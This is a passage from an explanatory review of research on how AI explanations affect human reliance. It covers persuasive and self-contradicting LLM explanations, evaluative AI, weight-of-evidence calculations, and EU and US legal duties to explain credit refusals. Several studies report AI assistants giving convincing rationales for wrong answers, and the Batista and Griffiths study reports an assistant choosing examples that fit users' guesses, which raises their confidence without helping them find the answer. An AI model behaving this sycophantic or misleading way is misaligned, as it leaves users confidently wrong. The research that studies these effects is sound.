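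The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared. In each group, between 22% and 31% of people were more accurate than GPT-4o. This share was lower with persuasive explanations, but the difference was not significant.

Marusich and colleagues compared their explanations with ones from newer language models and expect the newer ones to produce similar results. This is a guess, since no participant read the newer explanations. Participants also saw each explanation only once and could not argue with it or ask questions.

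### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured overreliance more directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people in the United States eight yes-or-no factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

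An "explanation" here means details that support the answer. In the terms used for loans, it makes claims about the world, not about how Theta reached the answer. To get explanations for wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. They found these explanations similar to what ChatGPT wrote when simply asked the question.

| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
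|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Every question had two answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong had agreed with it. The overreliance rate was therefore 78.2% for an answer alone, 82.8% with an explanation and 68.2% with sources. These rates may be unusually high because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had answered incorrectly.

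Whether an explanation helps overall depends on how often the system is right. When people had no sources, an explanation raised their accuracy by 11 points where Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points where Theta was wrong. At those rates, explanations would raise overall accuracy for any system that is right more than about 30% of the time. If people have sources, the system would have to be right more than about 57% of the time for an explanation to help. A company could therefore truthfully report that explanations improve its users' decisions even though they also make the system's mistakes harder to catch.

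Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. Clicking may not account for the whole difference, because more careful people may have clicked more often.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions evidently helped some readers reject the wrong answer, but most still accepted it. The researchers did not create the contradictions deliberately or assign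 them at random, so differences between the questions may also have affected the result.

### An experiment in which explanations helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a much larger benefit. They divided 80 science and engineering students into groups of 20 and gave them ten difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. ChatGPT-5 answered each question, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of its ten answers were right.

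| What came with ChatGPT-5's answer | Accuracy | Accepted its right answers | Corrected its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were the only group to do better than ChatGPT-5 alone, which scored 60%. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made students more trusting, students would also have agreed with more wrong answers.

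About 16 points of the 24-point gain came from accepting right answers, and the other 8 came from correcting wrong ones. Each group had 80 chances to correct an error. Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations did best but still corrected fewer than half of the errors (38), while students who saw only the answer corrected 22.

The difference in overall accuracy was large and statistically significant. The evidence on error correction is less reliable, because the paper prints the same test statistic for both measures, and one is probably a copying mistake. No group worked without AI help, so the experiment can't show whether students given only ChatGPT-5's answer did better than they would have without it. The experiment had 20 students per group and one set of ten questions, so somebody should repeat it before an organisation relies on it.

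The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one study, 27 students first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and finally saw an explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the AI's answer, then was 48.8% after they saw the explanation or heatmap. Their confidence barely changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation or heatmap.

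In a larger study of 100 students, those without AI help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of the four groups, but this difference fell just short of significance.

### Whether it matters that readers can check

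These results may conflict because an explanation helps when readers can check its reasoning themselves. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of the explanation with the text. The people judging incomes could not do that. An explanation might include facts such as a person's degree and long working hours, but these were already in the table, and reasoning from them could not establish what that particular person earned.

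The results of Kim and colleagues partly support this idea. People resisted wrong answers more often when the explanation contained a contradiction, which readers can detect without outside knowledge. Sources also let people check facts they didn't know, but most people never opened one, so having the means to check is not enough if checking takes effort.

Two results from Cohen and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it. The visual puzzles also contained everything needed to solve them, yet explanations did not help. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to match a verbal description to a visual pattern. The second result is that students given the experts' explanations scored 17 points lower than those given ChatGPT-5's, even though both sets covered the same LSAT questions and students could presumably check them equally well. Students rated ChatGPT-5's explanations as clearer,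 and that clarity may have made them easier to check, or the two sets may have differed in some other way.

Cohen and colleagues paid participants for each correct answer in all three studies, so payment doesn't explain the difference in results between the puzzles and the LSAT questions. But the language models and the quality of the explanations did differ, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause.

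The most defensible claim is that readers sometimes detect an error using an explanation they can check, but have little chance of doing so with one they can't. A better test would use the same decisions and explanations throughout and vary only whether readers had the information needed to check the explanations.

### What this means for suggested changes

None of these experiments showed people a suggested input change with a rationale and measured what they did next. The closest human study is still the career-counselling experiment by Upadhyay and colleagues, but its rejection letters didn't include a language model's explanation of why a change would work.

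Readers probably also agree more after reading an explanation of a counterfactual change, since this tendency appeared with both factual questions and predictions about people. This need not matter much for a claim about the model's output, because the bank can check the claim before sending the letter. It matters more for the reasons that follow "because", which the applicant usually can't check.

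Hong and Roth's result with people is also relevant, because applicants have to predict what the decision would be if their facts changed. It suggests that a rationale may make them much more confident but not much better at predicting. However, the students in that study could often answer the questions from general knowledge, and a bank's scoring rule may not follow common sense. Nobody has measured whether a rule that doesn't follow common sense makes readers more cautious or more dependent on the rationale.

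The LSAT result suggests giving applicants something they can work through, such as the scoring rule. Researchers could test this with the invented loan rule by showing every reader the refused application and saying that an income of 50 would have been enough. One group would get no reason, another would read that higher earners repay more reliably, and a third would see the formula. All three groups would then predict the bank's decision for an income of 50 and a debt of 45.

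Readers with the formula could calculate that the correct answer is a refusal, while those who had read about repayment might well expect approval. The experiment could also include suggested changes that don't work, to see which group notices. It would keep the suggestion fixed and test only the reasons given for it, unlike designs that withhold recommendations and present only evidence.

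## Evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

In most of the experiments on rationales, people saw a system's answer together with a text that supported it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, considers this a mistake for many important decisions. He proposes evaluative AI, in which a system usually withholds its answer and gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering.

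### Bluster and Prudence

Miller imagines two friends who both have excellent judgment. Bluster always states an answer, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you raise, but never tells you what to do. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. Their preference doesn't show that Prudence would help them more, and Miller himself cites experiments in which people least liked the designs that best protected them from bad advice.

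His main complaint about recommendations is that people can't tell when to trust them. Some ignore good advice, and others fixate on the recommended option and follow it even when it is wrong. Explanations were supposed to solve this, but many people barely read them.

A person who disagrees with the recommendation also gets little further help. Suppose the bank's system recommends refusing the invented loan applicant, with the explanation that an income of 50 would have been enough for approval. A loan officer who thinks the applicant is a good risk learns how far the application fell short, but not which facts count in the applicant's favour.

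Miller also argues that recommendations don't fit how experts think. Research on experienced decision makers suggests that they use intuition to pick a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it.

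His example of evaluative AI is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions.

1. The tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three likely ones, without saying which it favours.
2. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.
3. The tool lists the evidence on both sides. The lesion's colour, its position on the back, some scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.
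4. The doctor examines another diagnosis in the same way, or decides.

Some earlier designs make people wait for the recommendation or commit to an answer before seeing it. Miller regards these as delayed versions of Bluster, because the system still explains only its own choice. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running clinical case study, draws the same contrast between "recommend and defend" and giving evidence on both sides.

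Miller thinks recommendations may still be the best approach when an organisation makes large numbers of decisions. Evaluative AI is for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable for the result and has time to explore.

### How much a finding counts

A list of points for and against is hard to use without some idea of how much each one matters. One measure is the weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good popularised. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted it to explain the output of classifiers. For a hypothesis h and a finding e,

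weight of evidence = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

where P(e | h) is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true. The fraction inside the logarithm is called the likelihood ratio. If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, the ratio is 2 and the weight is log 2. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means that the finding has no bearing on it.

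To use a weight, a person also needs the prior odds, which are the odds of the hypothesis before the finding. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds after the finding = prior log-odds + weight of evidence.

In an invented example, a loan officer is considering the hypothesis that an applicant will default. One in five similar applicants defaults, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. This applicant missed a credit card payment last year, which is six times as common among people who default as among people who repay. The applicant has also held the same job for more than five years, which is half as common among people who default. The table uses natural logarithms.

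| | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Odds of default | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any findings | | | 0.25 | −1.39 | 20% |
| Missed a payment | 6 | +1.79 | 1.5 | +0.41 | 60% |
| Long time in the job | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.75 | −0.29 | 43% |

Now suppose the applicant had started the job only recently, and that this is twice as common among people who default as among those who don't. The last ratio becomes 2 instead of 0.5, and the odds become 0.25 × 6 × 2 = 3, a probability of 75%. Changing an input therefore changes a piece of evidence. If the bank refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 50%, this change also reverses the decision, so it is a counterfactual change in the usual sense. The officer can see how much the length of employment contributed and what other evidence was considered.

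The weights are only associations, though, so they don't show that staying in a job makes anyone more likely to repay.

Keeping the prior odds separate guards against the common mistake of ignoring them. Here, a finding that is six times as common among people who default as among those who repay raises the probability of default only to 60%, because most applicants repay. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues point out that many explanation methods don't display the prior. When they interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who had used their tool, most could answer questions with it, but some struggled with prior probabilities. Loan officers and applicants may well find them harder than the practitioners did.

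### When findings overlap

Multiplying 6 by 2 assumes that the two findings are independent once we know whether the person defaults. Among people who default, those who missed a payment must be no more likely than the others to be new in their jobs, and the same must hold among people who repay. This is doubtful, since people often miss payments because they are between jobs, in which case the calculation counts the same trouble twice.

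A conditional weight corrects for the overlap. It compares how common the second finding is among people who already have the first:

log [P(e₂ | e₁, h) / P(e₂ | e₁, not h)].

Suppose that, among people who missed a payment, a new job is only 1.2 times as common in those who default as in those who don't. The odds are then 0.25 × 6 × 1.2 = 1.8, and the probability is 64%, not 75%.

With conditional weights the total is exact, but each finding's share depends on the order in which the findings are considered. If the officer considers the new job first, it has a ratio of 2, and the missed payment then has a ratio of only 3.6, since 2 × 3.6 = 6 × 1.2. A system could therefore truthfully describe the missed payment as multiplying the odds by 6 or by 3.6. Estimating conditional weights also requires more data, because the data must include enough people with each combination of findings. This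 may be why builders often assume independence.

### An experiment with house prices

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested evaluative AI with 302 people recruited online. Each person judged whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, including its age, location and quality of construction. A simple model that treats the facts as independent supplied the weights of evidence, shown as bars.

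The researchers assigned people at random to three groups:

- The recommendation group saw the model's predicted price band and the weights for that band.
- The explanation-only group saw the same weights, but not which band they referred to.
- The evaluative group could see the weights for all three bands, but no prediction.

Participants divided 100 points among the bands to show how likely they thought each one was. The researchers scored these estimates with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on six of the 12, and did not tell participants this.

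| | Recommendation | Explanation only | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The evaluative group had a significantly better Brier score than either of the other groups. Its overreliance was much lower than the recommendation group's, but its underreliance (giving a different answer from the model's when the model is right) was significantly higher. The groups did not differ significantly in time.

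Overreliance fell just as far in the explanation-only group, so most of that improvement probably came from hiding the recommendation. Seeing evidence for every option made it much easier for people to find the correct answer when the model was right.

The benefit was modest. Someone who always gave their chosen band a probability of 50% would score 0.25 by the researchers' formula, which is better than every group's average. The groups did this poorly partly because half of the houses selected for the study came with misleading evidence.

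People can also work out the hidden prediction by adding up the bars. The three price bands were equally common in the data, so the model's prediction is the band with the largest total weight. This helps to explain how people could agree with the model's mistakes more than half the time without seeing its predictions.

In a second experiment, 95 other people did the same task and explained each decision in writing. Those shown evidence for every option mentioned the evidence more often, while the other groups relied more on what they already believed about houses. Some noticed that the evidence for two bands was about equally strong and realised that the model's prediction was uncertain, which they could not have seen from a recommendation alone.

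### An experiment with incomes

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four workers earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each worker, such as age, education and number of children, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

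A standard statistical model made the predictions. Kornowicz used SHAP values to sort the facts into evidence for and against an above-median income, displayed them as bars, and had GPT-4o put them into words. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, one group had to click a button to see each side of the evidence.

| Help available | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
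| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| All evidence shown | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and all evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154). The experiment therefore doesn't show that evaluative AI made people's estimates worse, but it gives no sign of an improvement either.

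Of the 91 people who could request evidence, 57 opened it in every round. Kornowicz calls the engagement superficial, which seems a little harsh given that this is nearly two thirds of the group. His better reason is that most people opened the evidence for and against within a few seconds of each other, so they seem to have been reading everything available rather than picking a hypothesis and testing it.

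When participants described how they had decided, those without help named 3.1 facts on average, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. The evaluative group may have relied on the system to weigh some of the evidence, although it gave them no recommendation.

### Why the two results differ

Much of the difference could be due to how often the model was wrong. In Le and colleagues' study, the evaluative group was 6.6 percentage points less accurate than the recommendation group on houses the model got right, but avoided the model's mistake 20.6 points more often on houses it got wrong. The gain in accuracy on those houses could be smaller, because someone who avoids one wrong price band may choose the other. Evaluative AI does better overall when the model is right half the time.

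Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 workers in his sample, or 75%. If people had behaved as they did with the houses, a model this accurate would have lost the evaluative group about 5.0 points and gained it at most 5.1, so the two effects would have cancelled out. The comparison is rough because the tasks and measures differ, but it suggests that the experiments conflict less than they seem to.

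Other differences probably also mattered. Kornowicz's question had only two answers, so evidence for one was evidence against the other. His participants had 20 facts to consider instead of six, and they had to click to see any evidence, whereas Le and colleagues displayed some from the start. Each person made only four estimates, so individual scores depended heavily on luck. Kornowicz also notes that the model was not much better than his participants, since 44% of the people without help outperformed it.

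Repeating one of the tasks with models that are right 50%, 75% and 90% of the time would show how much the error rate matters. Both studies also used members of the public, while Miller had in mind experts making serious decisions.

### A language model as the source of the arguments

Kornowicz used GPT-4o only to put computed evidence into words. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to testing a language model as the source of arguments for and against. European law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and give reasons. The researchers built a mock social media feed and asked 450 people in Germany to report its illegal posts and choose which legal provision each post broke.

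A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw one suggested provision, highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. Everyone with help reported two illegal posts, one with correct help and one with help that contained a planted error. In the version with arguments for and against, the researchers planted the error by giving the wrong provision stronger support and understating the case for the others.

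| | Suggestion with rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision chosen when the assistance was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision chosen when the assistance was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the assistance was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point difference with wrong assistance was large and highly significant. The difference was greatest when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one. When the wrong provision was plainly irrelevant, most people rejected it in either version.

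The experiment can't show that the arguments caused the improvement. The main accuracy comparisons leave out the people who had no help, and only one of the two kinds of assistance highlighted an answer in advance. The explanation-only group in the house-price experiment suggests that removing the highlighted answer might have been enough to produce the improvement.

Participants who saw arguments on both sides did not write better reasons for their own reports. Trained raters found no reliable difference between the three groups. (The paper's abstract states that a suggestion with a rationale can make people's reasons worse, but this analysis doesn't support that either.)

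Because the researchers planted the errors, we also can't tell from the results how often a language model's own arguments would be wrong or one-sided. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) mentions earlier work in which a language model searched biomedical papers for supporting and opposing evidence, but the evidence was about suggestions that a system had already made. Researchers have therefore done very little testing of language models in the role Miller describes.

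### Effort and missed good advice

Miller accepts that evaluative AI will probably take more mental effort than a recommendation. He also concedes that if people don't read explanations, they may not read evidence either. But he argues that people will be more willing to engage when they control which options to examine and when the system follows the way they already think.

The experiments give this reply mixed support. People who saw evidence for and against took no longer in the house-price experiment. They took about ten seconds longer per decision than with a recommendation alone in the income experiment, and about half a minute longer in the experiment on illegal posts. Kornowicz's groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the task, but a third of the people in his evaluative group skipped the evidence at least once, even though they were paid for accuracy.

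Underreliance is the more serious drawback, because a person who sees no recommendation can miss a correct one. Le and colleagues reply that the reduction in overreliance outweighed it, which is true of an experiment in which the model was wrong half the time. In Sekwenz and colleagues' figures, arguments on both sides gained 28 points when the assistance was wrong and lost 4.7 when it was right, so a recommendation would give better results overall if the assistant were right more than about 86% of the time. The loss of 4.7 points was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be quite different.

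A highly accurate system that makes harmless mistakes should therefore probably just give its answer. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest reserving arguments on both sides for uncertain or risky cases, such as when the model has low confidence. This would save time but miss cases where the model is confidently wrong.

### Evidence from the same fallible model

If a model is wrong, its evidence is likely to be wrong too, so Prudence is no safer than Bluster if both rely on the same bad information. Le and colleagues describe a house for which every piece of evidence favoured the medium price band and there was strong evidence against the high one. Everybody chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price.

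*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a working version of Miller's skin-lesion tool, in which the user picks a diagnosis and sees how much each visual feature supports it. The tool's predictions were about as accurate as those of the image classifiers it builds on. The researchers take this as a sign that its evidence is accurate too, but accurate predictions don't establish that, because a model with badly wrong feature weights can still reach the right diagnosis if the errors cancel out. The researchers have not yet tested the tool with doctors.

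People can use their own knowledge to correct some faults, but only those they recognise. In the house-price study, Le and colleagues propose multiplying each weight by a number for how much the person thinks the finding matters. A dermatologist who notices a high weight on thick hair in a photograph can set that finding's multiplier to zero.

Another approach is to gather evidence from several models. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models with different sources and styles of reasoning should argue over the hypotheses, using formal rules for how one argument supports or attacks another. This is a research proposal, not yet a tested system. It would also need to account for overlap between models, because two language models that learned from much the same text may make the same mistake, and the second one's agreement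 should then count for little.

People can also look at the original evidence instead of a model's account of it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open on the same screen. Two groups also saw written explanations, which either supported the verdict or explained why the model was more or less certain. The model was wrong on half the claims.

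One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. A document showed that this came from a misleadingly shortened quotation. According to the full quotation, a badly placed windmill might never generate that much, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. Readers can see what the shortened version left out without any expertise.

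Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and the explanations in 51.8%. Some 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most people never clicked on a source. Warren and colleagues think the difference arose because the documents were on the same screen.

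Participants accepted the model's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The type of explanation did not significantly change these rates. But people with explanations were less likely to open every document (55% and 57%, against 83% without them), so a fluent summary may reduce the checking that makes evidence useful.

Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show that access to them reduced overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also reports that people relied less on the model's advice, and were more confident, when they used the evidence. But they chose when to use it, and those who trusted the system less tended to use it more, so distrust may explain part of the pattern. Participants also chose between accepting the verdict and doing more research, and choosing research is easier than having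 to give the right answer.

Even original documents can mislead. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was trustworthy.

### Evidence chosen to suit the reader's idea

Miller's sequence begins with a person naming a hypothesis. If a language model then looks for evidence that fits it, the person may become more confident without learning anything. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can happen even when the user is perfectly rational and every piece of evidence is true.

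In a test of the idea, 557 people attempted a version of a classic puzzle in which they had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and their confidence in it. Between rounds, an assistant based on GPT-5.1 gave them another set that obeyed the rule.

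People can misjudge the weight of evidence an example provides if they don't know how it was chosen. Suppose a participant guesses that the rule is "rising by two" and the assistant offers 8, 10, 12 as a valid example. If the guess is correct, any valid example will fit it. If the rule is only that the numbers are even, a randomly chosen example might fit the guess, say, one time in 50. A participant who thinks the example is random will therefore assign it a likelihood ratio of 50. But if the assistant picked the example because it fits the guess, it would have appeared under either rule, so the true ratio is 1 and the weight of evidence is zero.

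Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. Let d₀ be the first example and p(h | d₀) the user's belief in each hypothesis after seeing it. The user picks a hypothesis h* in proportion to those beliefs, and the assistant generates a new example d₁ as if h* were true. Averaged over the possible choices of h* and d₁,

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

Across many users, belief in the true rule doesn't increase, but each user keeps seeing examples that fit one hypothesis and becomes steadily surer of it.

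The researchers varied how the assistant chose its examples. Confidence was on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How the assistant chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction about choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

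In a fifth group, whose assistant praised their thinking, 11.8% of people found the rule. The most worrying result is that the assistant without special instructions reduced discovery and raised confidence about as much as the one told to confirm people's guesses. It differed significantly from random examples on both measures, but discovery did not differ significantly between fitting and contradicting examples.

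The puzzle is abstract and participants had little at stake, so the effect might be weaker or stronger when people care about the question. Also, 16.1% of the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who received fitting examples, which may have somewhat distorted the comparison of confidence.

The results suggest that asking for evidence on both sides, as Miller recommends, may not be a sufficient remedy. Evidence against a hypothesis is still selected with that hypothesis in mind, and examples chosen to contradict people's guesses led to fewer discoveries than random examples did, although the researchers report no test of that difference.

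The tool in the house-price experiment avoids the problem because it calculates the weights for every price band by the same formula, whichever band the user looks at. A language model could imitate this by collecting evidence on all the options in a separate conversation, before it learns which one the user favours. Researchers could test this by giving one group of loan officers evidence collected this way and another group evidence collected after the officers stated their view, then comparing how often each group changed a wrong decision.

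## Legal duties and observation in practice

A lender that refuses an applicant has legal duties, whereas researchers running an experiment can choose which explanation to show people. European and American law both require accurate reasons for certain decisions, but neither clearly requires lenders to tell applicants what they could change.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman identified in court papers as CK a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. Her attempts to find out why led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

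The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information, and the company replied that its method was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had not explained enough. The company had sent CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight. It gave her nothing more after the ruling, but the city council of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that she had received all the information she was due.

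When CK went back to court, the Vienna judges saw clear signs that the information was also false. The score she had received showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The company may therefore have explained a score that was not used in the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that CK needed the data about her, the formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

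### What the judges required

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. That wording comes close to making faithfulness a legal duty. A persuasive account of how lenders usually think would not satisfy that duty, and a company can't avoid it by saying its model is complicated.

The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Most applicants could work through the invented loan rule, which has three terms, but a lender whose model has hundreds of inputs would have to send something else instead of its scoring rule.

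The EU's highest court said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU court wrote that such information "could in particular be appropriate". The press release isn't binding, and under either wording a counterfactual explanation is optional. Still, the court treated such explanations as a reasonable way to comply, eight years after Wachter and colleagues proposed them.

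The judges also explained that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision. The expert's list of CK's data began with her date of birth, address and sex, so a company that reported only the effect of a higher income could leave out the variations most useful for a challenge.

A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking access. Austria had a law that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the judges found that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

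### What the judgment leaves open

The judgment interprets the law and leaves CK's dispute to the Vienna court. It doesn't settle whether a suggested variation must be the smallest one that would change the result, whether the person must be able to make that change, or whether the company must honour the new result if they do.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify that the explanation matched the decision. The judges replied that CK has a separate right to check that her personal data are correct, and that the company would have to explain any difference between the two scores. But they didn't adopt the expert's list or say how an ordinary person could detect a false explanation that contained no visible contradiction.

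The judgment also doesn't address who or what may write the explanation, and it doesn't mention language models. The duty falls on the organisation that controls the data, so a lender could presumably have a language model draft the letter and would remain responsible for its contents.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. If a decision based on a system covered by the article significantly affects someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

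Article 86 of the EU AI Act mainly adds a right to an explanation when a human makes a decision using an AI system's output. It would cover a loan officer's decision that relied on a score, whereas the GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't require the explanation to include a counterfactual change.

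It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), amendments that took effect that month postponed the Act's high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and its original date was 2 August 2026, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But the article depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part, so applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

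### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had a more specific duty for much longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that refuse credit to give applicants the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that citing internal standards or a failed credit score is insufficient.

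Under *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation by the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car.

A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's residence was too short. A language model that expands that phrase into a friendly paragraph adds claims that the rule doesn't require, and each could be wrong. A notice that names only the factor can't contain the errors of direction that Van den Bulck and colleagues found.

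The interpretation also accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. Suppose the averages under the invented loan rule were these:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
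|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Debt | −8.0 | −9.0 | −6.0 |
| Years in job | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant falls short only on income, so the notice would list income. Compared with everyone, the applicant falls short by 2 points on debt, 1 point on years in the job and half a point on income, so the notice would list debt first. Both methods are acceptable.

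Neither notice would state that an income of 50 or a debt of 37.5 would have been enough, and the applicant couldn't work out those figures from the gaps. Matching the average income of those who just passed would mean earning 60, $10,000 more than the rule requires. Principal reasons compare the applicant with others, so they don't show how far the applicant is from approval, as a counterfactual change would.

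An applicant who acts on an accurate notice can also face a second obstacle. Some lenders score each application and have a person review only those that pass. If an application fails on its score, the notice must give reasons from the scoring stage. The applicant may improve the score and apply again, only for a reviewer to object to something else. Unlike the housing explanation, which failed because it omitted a known reason, the lender's notice disclosed everything the lender had considered.

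### Withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB once explained in two circulars how these duties applied to AI. The first, from 2022, covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The law firm Krieg DeVault restates the principle that a lender cannot excuse missing reasons by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. In the second, Circular 2023-03, the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons did not accurately describe why an AI system had led to a refusal.

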